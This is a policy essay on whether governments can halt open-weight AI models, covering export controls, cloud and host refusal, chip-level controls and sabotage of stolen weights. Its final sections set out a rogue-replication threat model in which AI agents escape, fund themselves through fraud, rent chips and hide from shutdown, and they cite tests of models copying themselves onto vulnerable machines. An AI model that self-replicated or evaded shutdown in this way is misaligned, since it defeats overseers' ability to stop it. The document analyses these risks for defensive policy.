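According to an article in National Law Review, the rule also exempted any model trained with less computing than the most advanced published model. If somebody had published weights that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, closed models below that level would have become exempt too. The drafters evidently saw little point in controlling models no better than those anyone could download. Anthropic made nearly the same argument about Kimi K2.7 in June 2026, but it compared the models' capabilities, which are a better measure than the computing used to train them. The Trump administration had rescinded the rule in May 2025, so neither side could rely on it by then.

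Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also starts from the fact that developers lose control once weights are public. He concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place that something has to pass through and where a government can delay or block it.

For an American developer's weights, one such point is before publication, while they are still unpublished technology held by a single company that is easy to find. The obstacle is constitutional, because if weights count as speech, requiring a developer to get permission before publishing them is a restraint that American courts rarely allow. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and thinks any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections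 however courts decide.

American export law has no such control over whether a Chinese developer publishes a model, but it can make the next model harder to train. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 covers certain data centres outside China that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies remotely. Some operators already doing so need permission by February 17, 2027 to continue. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports a source's estimate that the rule could delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), until early 2027 or later. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases could come more than a year apart, up from about six months, if it lost all its overseas computing.

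These forecasts come from unnamed people and describe a worst case, and Commerce will decide requests one by one. Chinese developers are also building systems on Huawei's chips, although an analyst told VOA that China still struggles to supply enough computing for training. If the forecasts are roughly right, the rule considerably slows the arrival of new weights but doesn't affect anyone running the old ones.

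### What Washington has considered against Chinese open-weight models

A year before the computing rule, the administration was publicly friendly to open-weight models. In a post on August 5, 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios contrasted this position with the talk of banning such models a year earlier. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) interpreted the post as opposition to export controls on them. Privately, the administration was already divided. Commerce had drafted rules that summer to keep Chinese open models out of domestic supply chains, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked the rules, according to Axios reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*.

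Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and staff changes in the White House gave supporters of restrictions another chance. When Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought it seemed certain that some Chinese companies would end up on the list. Moonshot still released K3's weights on July 27 (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

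The options under discussion work quite differently. The last column below is a judgement about how each would affect weights that people have already downloaded.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect on weights already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Suppliers of US-controlled goods and technology, who need a licence to sell to a listed company | None; the company may struggle to build its next model |
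| Treasury sanctions | Americans who deal with the sanctioned company | Paid contracts with the developer end; running a file one already has may not count as a dealing |
| Procurement rules | Government agencies and their contractors | They stop using the model for the work the rules cover |
| Security duties and liability for hosts | US companies that run the model for customers | Some hosts drop it; customers can go abroad or run it themselves |
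| Official warnings | Nobody | Cautious companies may give it up |

The legality of sanctions is also uncertain because the emergency-powers statute behind most of them forbids the president to restrict "informational materials". Legion Legaltech has already argued that Fable and its outputs fall under that exception, and a company sued for using free Chinese weights could make a similar argument. An executive order on foreign technology in American networks may suit Chinese models better. The Harvard Law Review essay considered the order a bad basis for the June directive because it concerns imports, but Chinese weights arriving on American machines look more like an import.

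Industry responded over the summer by campaigning against restrictions on open models. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, it won more than it had asked for. A June 2 executive order had called for a voluntary government review of advanced models' hacking abilities before release, but the framework that followed in August excluded open-weight models. The article agrees with the campaign that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that open models, like closed ones, pose foreseeable risks in ordinary use that their developers should have to reduce.

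That objection is stronger because a halt on an open-weight model can fully work only before release, so these models need a review before release more than hosted models do. The exemption probably changes little for Chinese developers, who had few reasons to volunteer for an American review. It matters more for American companies that publish weights.

According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation as of mid-October. The newsletter describes a mix of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models that recommends similar measures: building an American alternative, finding out which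 models are running where, sharing information on threats, penalising illicit distillation, and agreeing durable rules with allies. The computing rule had taken effect the day before the report's date. So at the beginning of December 2026, an American company could still download and run Kimi K3 for most purposes.

### Whether it helps to bind the people who obey

The committee's chairmen argue, by comparison with Huawei, that acting early would spare the country a costly removal. A House committee warned in 2012 that the Chinese company's network equipment was a threat, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and taxpayers later paid billions of dollars to remove it. The chairmen fear that Chinese models will become just as embedded. According to the report, the models' behaviour and security can also differ in ways ordinary tests may miss.

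Some figures support the worry about dependence. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Chinese models handle roughly 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, and that Alibaba's Qwen family has been downloaded over a billion times. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of American business, and downloads include repeat and automated ones, so both figures probably overstate how many organisations rely on these models. The House report found that much of the use is hard to track. A Qwen model inside a company's software may carry another name, which would make it harder for inspectors to spot than a Huawei antenna on a mast.

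Critics reply that restrictions would bind only people who obey the law. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether controlling one provider of a capability controls the capability itself, or only determines who can get it easily and who must look elsewhere. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would do little against domestic misuse and would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, which would defeat the purpose of releasing the models openly. The Decoder expects that a ban would do little to reduce the hacking risk and could create new risks, since defenders use open models too.

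Halting a hosted model could also drive its users to other models. French president Emmanuel Macron warned after the Fable 5 suspension that America's ability to switch models off overnight would damage its own AI companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model free of borders. They say this was no coincidence, but that can be true only of the marketing, since training a leading model takes much longer than a day. Their larger point is still serious for anyone who values the power to halt. Each time a government uses that power on a hosted model, it gives customers a reason to prefer weights that no government can switch off. Another Just Security article argues similarly that shutting down American open-weight development would probably leave China's progress untouched and send more of the world to Chinese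 models.

Supporters of restrictions can accept much of this and still argue that fewer users and fewer hosts mean less use. The argument is reasonable, because all the traffic on OpenRouter, for instance, goes to copies that companies run for others, and many of those customers would probably switch to another model before buying their own hardware. How much safety this adds depends on the danger. Restrictions would help against hidden flaws or dependence on China, because the ordinary companies and agencies at risk follow procurement rules. They would do little to stop criminals, because liability rules will not deter them. Last autumn the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

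Scaring off reputable hosts could make criminal use harder to notice. A company that runs an open-weight model for customers can watch for misuse and close accounts, much as the developer of a hosted model can. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, has predicted that the administration will create enough legal uncertainty to make regulated businesses back off. He warns against scaring the largest cloud companies into dropping Chinese models, because that would drive start-ups to "sketchier providers". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims and paying more attention to the firms that provide access to models. Requiring hosts to monitor their customers would preserve this check on misuse, while open-ended liability might persuade them to leave the business.

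China's government is best placed to stop new Chinese weights from getting out. In October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, with possible limits on the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that developers have already become more careful. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba unveiled its latest Qwen flagship without releasing the weights. If the ministry adopts the proposal, it could hold back a dangerous model while a Chinese company still has the only copy. But the ban would not remove Kimi K3's weights from the machines of those who have downloaded them since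 July.

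## What it takes to run a copy, and who can refuse it

Running the downloaded weights of Kimi K3 requires chips with enough memory. Most people who want to use a model of that size don't own such chips, so they rent them from a cloud company or pay a firm that already runs the model. Either can turn them away. A government that cannot recall the weights may therefore still achieve a partial halt by getting hardware owners to refuse to let the model run on their chips. The effect depends on how much hardware a copy needs and whether the owners can tell which model a customer is running.

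### How much memory a copy needs

Hardware normally has to hold all of a model's parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, in memory while the model runs. The minimum memory is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up, which is one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. People with a copy often convert it to fewer bits per parameter, which makes the file smaller but somewhat reduces the model's quality.

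Mistral Large 4, made by the French company Mistral, is one of the largest models anyone can download. The company offered it as a hosted preview on October 6, 2026 and published the weights on October 29, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. During those 23 days, Mistral could have halted it completely. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) gives its size as about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which roughly 52 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). The model consists largely of 128 specialised subnetworks, only a few of which process each token. The others must still stay in memory because they may be needed for the next token.

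The table applies the rule to this model and to a much smaller one. Each accelerator in the table is a data-centre chip with 141 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's H200.

| | Mistral Large 4, 8 bits | Mistral Large 4, 4 bits | 27-billion-parameter model, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters × bytes | 1,050 GB | 525 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Divided by 141 GB | 7.4 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Hardware needed | 8 accelerators | 4 by the rule, 5 for the file Mistral published | One gaming card with 24 or 32 GB |

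The rule gives a minimum. Mistral's 4-bit file is larger, at about 610 GB, probably because such formats store extra scaling numbers and keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral asks for four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips to run the model. Both chips have more memory than the H200. For its earlier Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters at 8 bits, Mistral says one machine with eight H200s is enough. That fits the rule, since eight H200s have a total of 1,128 GB of memory.

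Some of the space left over goes to the key-value cache, a working memory that holds intermediate results for every token the model has read or written so far. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives its size for one user as 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2 bytes. A hypothetical but plausible large model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head would need about a quarter of a megabyte per token, so caching 100,000 tokens for one user would take roughly 25 GB. Each user needs a separate cache, but all users can share one set of weights.

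According to Spider's Web, the Hugging Face team confirmed that Mistral Large 4 runs on a single Apple desktop with 512 GB of memory, at about 15 tokens per second. The 4-bit file would not fit there, so this must have been a more compressed version. Lautier lists files of 233 GB at 1 bit and 302 to 378 GB at 2 bits, and notes that there is no public measurement of how much the compression reduces quality. The reduction could be large. Even so, a determined individual can run some version of a trillion-parameter model without needing a data centre.

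### How many agents a cluster could have run

When a cloud company refuses a customer or the police seize a cluster, a useful measure of the halt is how many model instances can no longer run there. An instance is one agent or conversation in progress, and many instances can share one copy of the weights.

Each token requires about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Mistral Large 4 has 52 billion active parameters, so it needs about 104 billion operations per token. The 27-billion-parameter model needs about 54 billion if it uses all its parameters for every token. Mistral Large 4 therefore needs only about twice as much arithmetic as the smaller model, although it takes 39 times the memory.

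Arithmetic seldom limits the number of agents, though. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the time per token as the time to read the weights from memory or the time to do the arithmetic for all users being served together, whichever is longer. With few users, reading takes longer. An H200 needs about 30 milliseconds to read its entire memory, so if producing one token for each agent requires reading most of it, each agent gets roughly 30 tokens per second. At that speed, 20 agents on eight H200s would use less than 1% of the chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity. An operator adding agents runs out of memory for caches long before reaching that capacity.

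Suppose a government denies somebody a cluster of 1,000 H200s, or 125 machines with eight chips each. Each machine can hold one copy of Mistral Large 4. The table shows the leftover memory divided by the cache of the invented model above.

| Version of the model | Memory left per machine | Agents on the cluster, 100,000 tokens each | Agents on the cluster, 10,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 78 GB | 375 | 3,875 |
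| 4 bits, 610 GB file | 518 GB | 2,625 | 26,250 |

These figures are rough. Mistral's real cache may be smaller, and operators could free more room by compressing it or by spreading one copy of the 8-bit version across 16 chips. Agents also spend time waiting for other software, during which the chips can serve other agents. Still, refusing an operator a cluster of this size plausibly prevents thousands of agents from running at once, while refusing a single eight-chip machine prevents perhaps twenty with long tasks.

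### How a company would recognise the model

A company can easily refuse a customer who names the model, but if the customer hides which model it is, the company has to identify it from the file or from the model's behaviour.

The simplest check is a checksum, a short code computed from the whole file. Two identical files have the same checksum, so a company can compare an upload with a list of forbidden models in seconds. But changing one parameter changes the checksum, and so does converting the model from 8 bits per parameter to 4.

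Better methods look for resemblance to the original model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe tests of a model's ancestry and watermarks that a developer puts into the weights so that copies stay recognisable after modification. A developer can also train in a fingerprint, such as an odd reply to a secret question, which an inspector can test without opening the file. Tse and colleagues concede that people can defeat both ancestry tests and weight watermarks with some effort. They think the methods still make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators work out afterwards which model someone used. Concordia AI and Z.ai produced the framework jointly, and Z.ai publishes the weights of its own models, which makes this concession somewhat more credible.

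All of this requires access to the file, or at least to the running model. The companies that could refuse differ mainly in how much access they have to either.

**Companies that serve open models** are best placed to refuse a copy. They load the weights themselves, so they know exactly what is in their catalogue and can withdraw a model for all their customers at once. They also see the traffic, and if a customer uploads a modified model under an invented name, they can run ancestry tests or ask it the secret questions. Mistral has some say too, because its licence requires anyone who offers Large 4 as a service to get a separate commercial agreement, which Mistral can decline to sign. Price also keeps ordinary users with these companies. Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens of output, so the Apple desktop, running day and night, produces less than $3 worth of text a day. People who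 run the model at home are paying extra for privacy or control, and those a host has turned away also have a reason to pay more.

**Cloud providers** that rent out bare machines know who is paying and how many chips they use, but normally not what the chips are computing. Eight accelerators rented for a month look like any small company's project. A provider could inspect customers' memory, but few businesses would accept that, and the industry is moving toward hiding customers' data from providers. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics chip with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even from whoever runs the machine. Developers want this because it protects their weights from a dishonest cloud employee, but it protects a customer with forbidden weights just as well. A cloud provider can therefore refuse a particular customer more easily than a particular model. Identity checks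 would catch some careless criminals and hinder a model that tried to rent machines for itself.

**File-hosting sites** can scan any public file they host at any time. An uploader who expects this can encrypt, split or modify the file first, or share it by torrent instead.

**Chip sellers** cannot recognise a model, because they sell the hardware before anyone decides what to run on it. They can only refuse buyers, and refused buyers find intermediaries. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a paper by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a US Justice Department case about a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough for over 600 machines with eight each. Refusing a sale also has no effect on chips already in use.

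None of these checks can stop someone who owns the hardware and already has the file, because that person needs nothing further from any of these companies.

### What removal from hosting sites has achieved

Removal has made models less convenient to get, but the known cases don't show that it made any of them unavailable. Meta sent takedown requests for LLaMA in 2023, but the files remained easy to find. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive message board. People had already downloaded it, and copies remained available elsewhere.

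In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator. Programs that automatically downloaded the model from that page stopped working until someone pointed them to another address. Other people had kept copies, some on Hugging Face itself, and the model stayed in wide use. Neither Runway nor Hugging Face was trying to suppress the model, so the people keeping copies faced little opposition. A determined campaign to remove copies would achieve more, at least on sites that cooperated.

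The number of files makes such a campaign laborious. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of them derivatives. Tse and colleagues note that when people modify a model and upload it again, the original's restrictions on use do not reliably carry over to the new page. A moderator who searches for the licence or the original name will miss those versions. Tse and colleagues still regard distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining means of control after release, and recommend moving customer checks and usage monitoring to them.

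A takedown deters casual misuse and gives law-abiding companies a clear signal to stop. The cases discussed here don't show how many would-be users gave up, which is what a government would most want to know. The law mostly binds developers, so hosts that take a copy down often do so voluntarily, and a site abroad may not act at all.

### Building the refusal into chips

Controls built into chips might detect what customers run even if companies cannot. Several researchers propose such controls, which would apply wherever the owner took the chips.

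The proposals vary in how selective they are. Export controls set a fixed limit on the performance of chips sold to certain buyers, while a kill switch would turn off a whole chip remotely. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that a fixed limit is no use to a country that normally wants its chips to run advanced AI at full speed, and that a kill switch would also stop unrelated work on the same system. It argues for chips that slow AI down only when necessary. It also cites a recent survey which found that hardware mechanisms meant to enforce rules are still largely policy proposals, not designs an engineer could build.

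Gomes would use a scheme called FlexHEG, which puts a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to check that the owner follows agreed rules. He suggests starting with three:

1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
2. The most capable models run only as registered instances, so that nobody can make unauthorised copies of them.
3. Chips report in periodically, and those that miss a deadline lose some of their abilities but do not shut down.

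For offline machines, Gomes proposes licences that the chip checks locally and the owner renews from time to time. The second of the three rules is the only one aimed directly at unauthorised copies. It restricts how people deploy models, although Gomes writes that the rules don't.

The second rule also runs into the recognition problem. A chip that blocks models on a forbidden list will still run a copy whose owner has altered it enough. A chip that runs only approved models avoids this, but then every student who adjusts a model for a class project needs somebody's approval, or an exemption that others can abuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the approved-models version for a world in which an authority controls nearly all AI chips. It concludes that such a system might be feasible but very difficult for a model that needs more than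 64 advanced chips, and is likely infeasible for one that runs on consumer hardware. Mistral Large 4 can run on eight advanced chips or one desktop computer.

The technology for preventing copies is also at an early stage. Gomes points to Keyfort, a research system that can securely move protected software between machines without leaving a second working copy. Its published tests covered up to 16 kilobytes of data, and the 4-bit file of Mistral Large 4 is about 38 million times larger. Most confidential computing still runs on ordinary processors, and graphics chips were on average 12 times faster than these in tests with DeepSeek's models.

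Other researchers try to make the weights useless on the wrong hardware. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three ways. A developer can encrypt the weights so that only a verified secure chip decrypts them, or tie the calculation to tiny manufacturing differences that identify a single chip. The third way is to build each chip with a single model in it, as the company Taalas does, so there is no separate file to copy. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) reports a lock inside the model, tested on image classification, that makes the answers no better than guesses for anyone without authorisation. It was developed partly because ordinary further training can overwrite earlier locks of this kind. These methods could make a stolen file useless, provided the thief doesn't also get the key, but they don't help with weights that a developer has published in usable form.

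Gomes acknowledges that old chips are another gap. He compares the transition to phasing out leaded petrol and ozone-damaging chemicals, when governments tolerated old products for years while new ones met stricter standards. The comparison works for total computing power, since fewer agents can run outside the system as uncontrolled chips wear out, but it works badly for single copies, because one surviving machine with eight H200s is enough to run one.

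### What hardware controls would cost

A chip that can report on its owner or block its own use is useful to any government that wants to watch or punish people, whatever that government's view of AI safety. Gomes cites a 2024 warning that such controls would let governments shut down computing they find inconvenient, including ordinary business that competes with a favoured company. He also cites the policy researcher Lennart Heim, who said that even allied countries might avoid chips with a remote off-switch. The proposed safeguards are sensible. Several parties would have to sign before anyone could throttle a chip, auditors would read a tamper-evident log of every action, and the rules would expire unless lawmakers renewed them. But these safeguards depend on governments agreeing to limit a power they could otherwise use alone.

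The burden could be heavier for countries with little computing power. Gomes reports that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer graphics chips. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in large AI clusters, and China about 15%. A health ministry elsewhere can often get a capable model only by downloading a small one and running it on ordinary servers. If chips need a foreign licence to run it, the ministry depends on a foreign licensing office instead of a foreign cloud.

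Gomes supports hardware controls largely because he thinks restricting the models themselves would hurt poor countries more. He would have regional bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur run the checks, and warns that without such institutions, poor countries could use the system but not govern it. His argument against banning open weights is persuasive, but his case for the controls is weaker, because the institutions that would make them fair don't exist yet, and a few chip companies and their governments could introduce the controls without those institutions.

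### Smaller models with the same abilities

All these ways of refusing work less well if the same ability fits on less hardware, which has been the trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared leading closed models with open ones small enough to run on a single gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which it priced at under $2,500. The small models performed as well as the world's best models had 6 to 12 months earlier.

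Small models overtook GPT-4 within two years on GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard multiple-choice science questions. In June 2023 GPT-4 scored 31%, not far above guessing. Epoch AI lists it at 1.8 trillion parameters, although OpenAI never confirmed a figure. In May 2025 an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored 61%. Stored at 4 bits per weight, that model takes up about 4 GB and fits on an ordinary laptop. Closer to the frontier, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG scored 74% in July 2025, one point below the score OpenAI's o1 had reached seven months earlier.

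Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the gap in real work may be longer. The comparison also ends in August 2025, and it would be rash to assume the same gap for the long, complicated hacking tasks that worried officials in 2026. Still, the trend is bad for anyone relying on others to refuse to run a copy. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that models of this kind are within reach of billions of people. A smaller model also lets any cluster that remains available run more agents. On the cache assumption used above, 1,000 H200s could run about 5,000 long-context agents with a 27-billion-parameter model, nearly twice as many as with Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits.

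### Which uses need scale

Refusal limits how much a holder can do with a copy. Whether that prevents harm depends on how much computing the harmful task takes.

Searching for unknown flaws in many programs takes a lot of computing power. Suppose one serious attempt uses 5 million tokens and an attacker wants to make 1,000 attempts. The Apple desktop, at 15 tokens per second, would need more than ten years. One machine with eight H200s, running 21 agents at a cautious 20 tokens per second each, would need four to five months. The cluster of 1,000 chips could run all the attempts at once and finish in about three days. Denying the attacker the cluster gives defenders months to find and repair the same flaws. Running a commercial service, automating a research programme or keeping thousands of agents active against thousands of targets is similarly hard without data-centre hardware, and people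 who try it on rented machines leave records with the rental companies.

Some tasks that sound large need little computing. The desktop produces about 1.3 million tokens a day, enough for over 4,000 fraudulent emails, each written for its recipient, if each takes 300 tokens. Spam filters would probably limit the sender more than computing power would.

Other uses need only one running copy for a short time. A person trying to make a pathogen is limited by materials and laboratory skill, and a few thousand tokens of good advice could supply the missing part. An attacker may get a working exploit for a known flaw in an afternoon, and the exploit then runs without the model. Removing a model's safeguards can also be a one-time job. Tse and colleagues point out that once a skilled team has done it, people without that skill can use the altered version.

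They argue that the risk from the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced groups, because running and retraining them takes serious hardware and expertise. This is still true of retraining a trillion-parameter model, but the argument is already weaker for running one, since the Apple desktop can do it, and it will weaken further if models with the same abilities keep shrinking. Refusing a customer a cluster would then still prevent a campaign with thousands of agents, but it wouldn't stop someone from using a model to get pathogen advice or write a single exploit.

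## Stopping copies whose holder refuses

Orders, recalls and refusals to rent out chips all depend on somebody complying. A foreign state that has stolen a model's weights will not comply with another government's order, and a model that had copied itself out of its developer's systems and kept itself running presumably would not either. Governments can only bargain with these holders, put pressure on them or use force.

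The effect of a response depends on whether it reaches the running copies or the stored file. A running copy needs chips, electricity and usually a network connection, and someone trying to stop it can attack any of these. But even a large model's weights fit on an ordinary hard drive, and the holder can use that drive to restart the model on any suitable machine. A response that stops the running copies but misses the drive therefore only delays the holder. How much the delay helps depends on what the holder was doing.

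### A state with a stolen copy

Suppose the American government learns that a rival's intelligence service has the weights of a leading closed model. It could demand that the rival delete them, but a promise to do so would be worth little, because outsiders can't tell a deleted file from a hidden one. Promises about how the model is used are easier to check, because running many thousands of agents takes a data centre, which is hard to hide, and an attack carried out with the model may leave traces on the victims' machines.

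Diplomacy probably has its best chance with the narrower request that the thief guard the file and not sell or publish it. The thief has reason to agree, because the model is worth more to it if few others have it, and criminals who downloaded a published copy would target the thief's own banks and power stations, among others. An agreement would leave the developer's country facing one hostile holder instead of thousands.

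Sanctions can punish a theft and discourage the next one, and chip controls can limit how many agents the thief runs. But neither deletes the stolen weights, and a large state already has plenty of chips. A government that imposes sanctions also has to explain why, which may tell the thief how it was found out. Sanctions may do more good as a threat, because a thief who faces severe sanctions if the weights ever appear online has a reason to keep them private. A government that imposes every sanction on the first day has little left to threaten the thief with.

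The best-known account of how states might sabotage each other's AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They start from the fear that one state will build an AI capable enough to let it dominate all the others. To prevent this, its rivals would spy on the project and then interfere covertly, for instance through hackers or insiders who spoil the training. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply and, as a last resort, strike the building with missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that because the major powers can all do this to each other, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured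 destruction, and think it already exists.

The threat works best against a model still in training. Training a leading model occupies an enormous cluster for weeks or months, and a well-timed interruption loses the builder time it cannot get back. A stolen model has already finished training. The thief needs only enough hardware to run it, so a saboteur has much less to destroy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose different measures against theft. They want states to guard weights as they guard other sensitive information about weapons, and to track advanced chips much as they track fissile material. Guarding the weights helps only before the theft, though tracking chips could still limit what a thief does afterwards.

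The most immediate problem for anyone who wants to sabotage a stolen copy is finding it. Eight accelerators are enough to run a model the size of Mistral Large 4, and an intelligence service could easily miss them in a ministry basement, though it could hardly miss a training project with tens of thousands of chips. A saboteur with poor information could also attack the wrong data centre, and its owner would see the attack as unprovoked.

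Even if the saboteur finds the machines, the thief can restart the model from a backup. The saboteur might instead alter the weights so that the model makes mistakes, but a thief who suspects this can compare checksums of the working file and the backup. To stop the model permanently, the saboteur would have to destroy every copy, and could never be sure of having done so. Backups also protect a training project, since developers regularly save their progress, but they protect a finished model much better.

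Sabotage could also start a wider conflict. The victim may treat a quiet intrusion as ordinary espionage, but it is unlikely to treat a missile or an attack on its power supply that way, and neither side knows for certain which attacks the other would tolerate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres away from cities. This could prevent some mistakes in a contest over large, known training sites, but it helps less with a stolen file that the thief denies having. A thief that expects sabotage also has good reason to make more copies, keep them in more places and use the model sooner, so the threat could increase the number of copies.

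Despite these objections, disabling the cluster behind a large operation for a few weeks would give defenders more time, as refusing to rent one out would. That could be worth some risk if they use the time, but sabotage is close to useless for taking the model away from the thief.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, 2026), Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, rather than trying to win the race to advanced AI or slow it. Such preparations work against a stolen copy even if nobody knows where the file is. Ordinary deterrence can also work without finding the file. A state has territory, trade and officials to lose, so other governments can threaten to retaliate if it uses the model in an attack, provided they can tell who attacked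 them.

### A copy that runs itself

A model without a human holder has none of these things to lose. Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes examined this case in November 2024, when agents were much weaker than they are now. They wrote *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. They imagined a population of agents that no human controls and considered what it would have to do at each stage:

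1. **Get out.** The weights leave the developer's control, through publication, theft or the model's own actions, and some copies run without a human in charge.
2. **Earn money.** The agents find an income, for example from online fraud.
3. **Grow.** They spend the income on buying or renting chips, and run more copies of themselves.
4. **Survive.** The authorities notice and try to shut them down, and the agents have to hide or move.
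5. **Cause harm.** A population that has become large and durable uses its numbers and resources to do serious damage.

Three researchers did not find any stage that would clearly stop a population of AI agents outside their developer's control. They concluded that the authorities would struggle to shut down agents spread across many hidden clusters of computers, because closing one cluster would leave the others running, and each might look from outside like a small company's servers. The researchers disagreed with each other, however, about whether the population would reach a large scale.

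On the memory assumptions used earlier for Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits, a machine with eight H200 chips holds about 21 agents working on long tasks. Ten thousand such agents would need about 480 machines, or roughly 3,800 chips, which would cost about $115 million at $30,000 per chip. The chip-smuggling network mentioned earlier moved hardware worth more than that, so people can secretly obtain this much. But the network had people to sign papers and receive deliveries, and investigators still found it. The best closed models may also be much larger than Mistral's, perhaps too large for one eight-chip machine even after compression, which would make their clusters harder to hide.

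How far the agents could grow depends heavily on whether the authorities can keep them from paying for computing. The authorities can't stop every online fraud, but keeping the proceeds from reaching chip sellers and cloud companies looks easier because there are far fewer of them. Still, renting a single eight-chip machine is routine, so cloud companies would have to check every customer. The agents might also fall behind over time. Once governments took the danger seriously, they could guard each new generation of chips more closely, leaving the agents with ageing hardware.

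The agents would also have to compete with criminals, who can use the same open-weight models for the same frauds and, unlike the agents, can open a bank account in person. A small population that nobody manages to eradicate therefore seems more plausible than one that keeps growing. Such a population might still be a costly nuisance, but to cause a catastrophe it would need more resources or abilities, or control over something important such as military systems.

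### What tests have added since 2024

Most of METR's analysis was necessarily speculative, but researchers have since tested some of the skills it assumed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the non-profit Palisade Research, reports that open-weight models told to copy themselves onto a vulnerable test machine succeeded in up to 33% of the runs in which they did not refuse, and that Claude Opus 4.6 installed a copy of an open-weight model in 81%.

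These rates would be much lower against a well-defended company. Each test machine had a single, fairly simple flaw, stored login details where real websites rarely leave them, and lacked the protections that real businesses add, such as intruder detection. The researchers also told the models which machine to attack and made sure it had suitable chips. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find a machine that is reachable, poorly defended and powerful enough to run it. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle to self-replication there, but they did not test it at scale.

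This obstacle also limits how quickly copies could spread. In the tests, making a copy took between 30 and 60 minutes, while companies typically need ten days to detect an intruder, according to a security report that Air and colleagues cite. If the number of copies doubled every hour, it would pass 16 million within a day. Far fewer vulnerable machines than that have enough memory for such a model, so growth would stall long before then. Smaller models could run on more machines, so the shrinking of capable models is a problem here too.

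The models in these tests were following instructions. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 seeing no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although models' success on its tests of the underlying skills had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. The ability to self-replicate would not now trigger a halt on its own at two leading developers. OpenAI has moved self-replication to a research category that does not delay releases, and Anthropic has dropped it from its list of abilities requiring stronger safeguards.

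Developers are in a strong position to stop agents running on the developers' own machines. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment early in the year, but could not have kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. Nobody has that kind of control over other people's machines in dozens of countries.

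### Three responses with global reach

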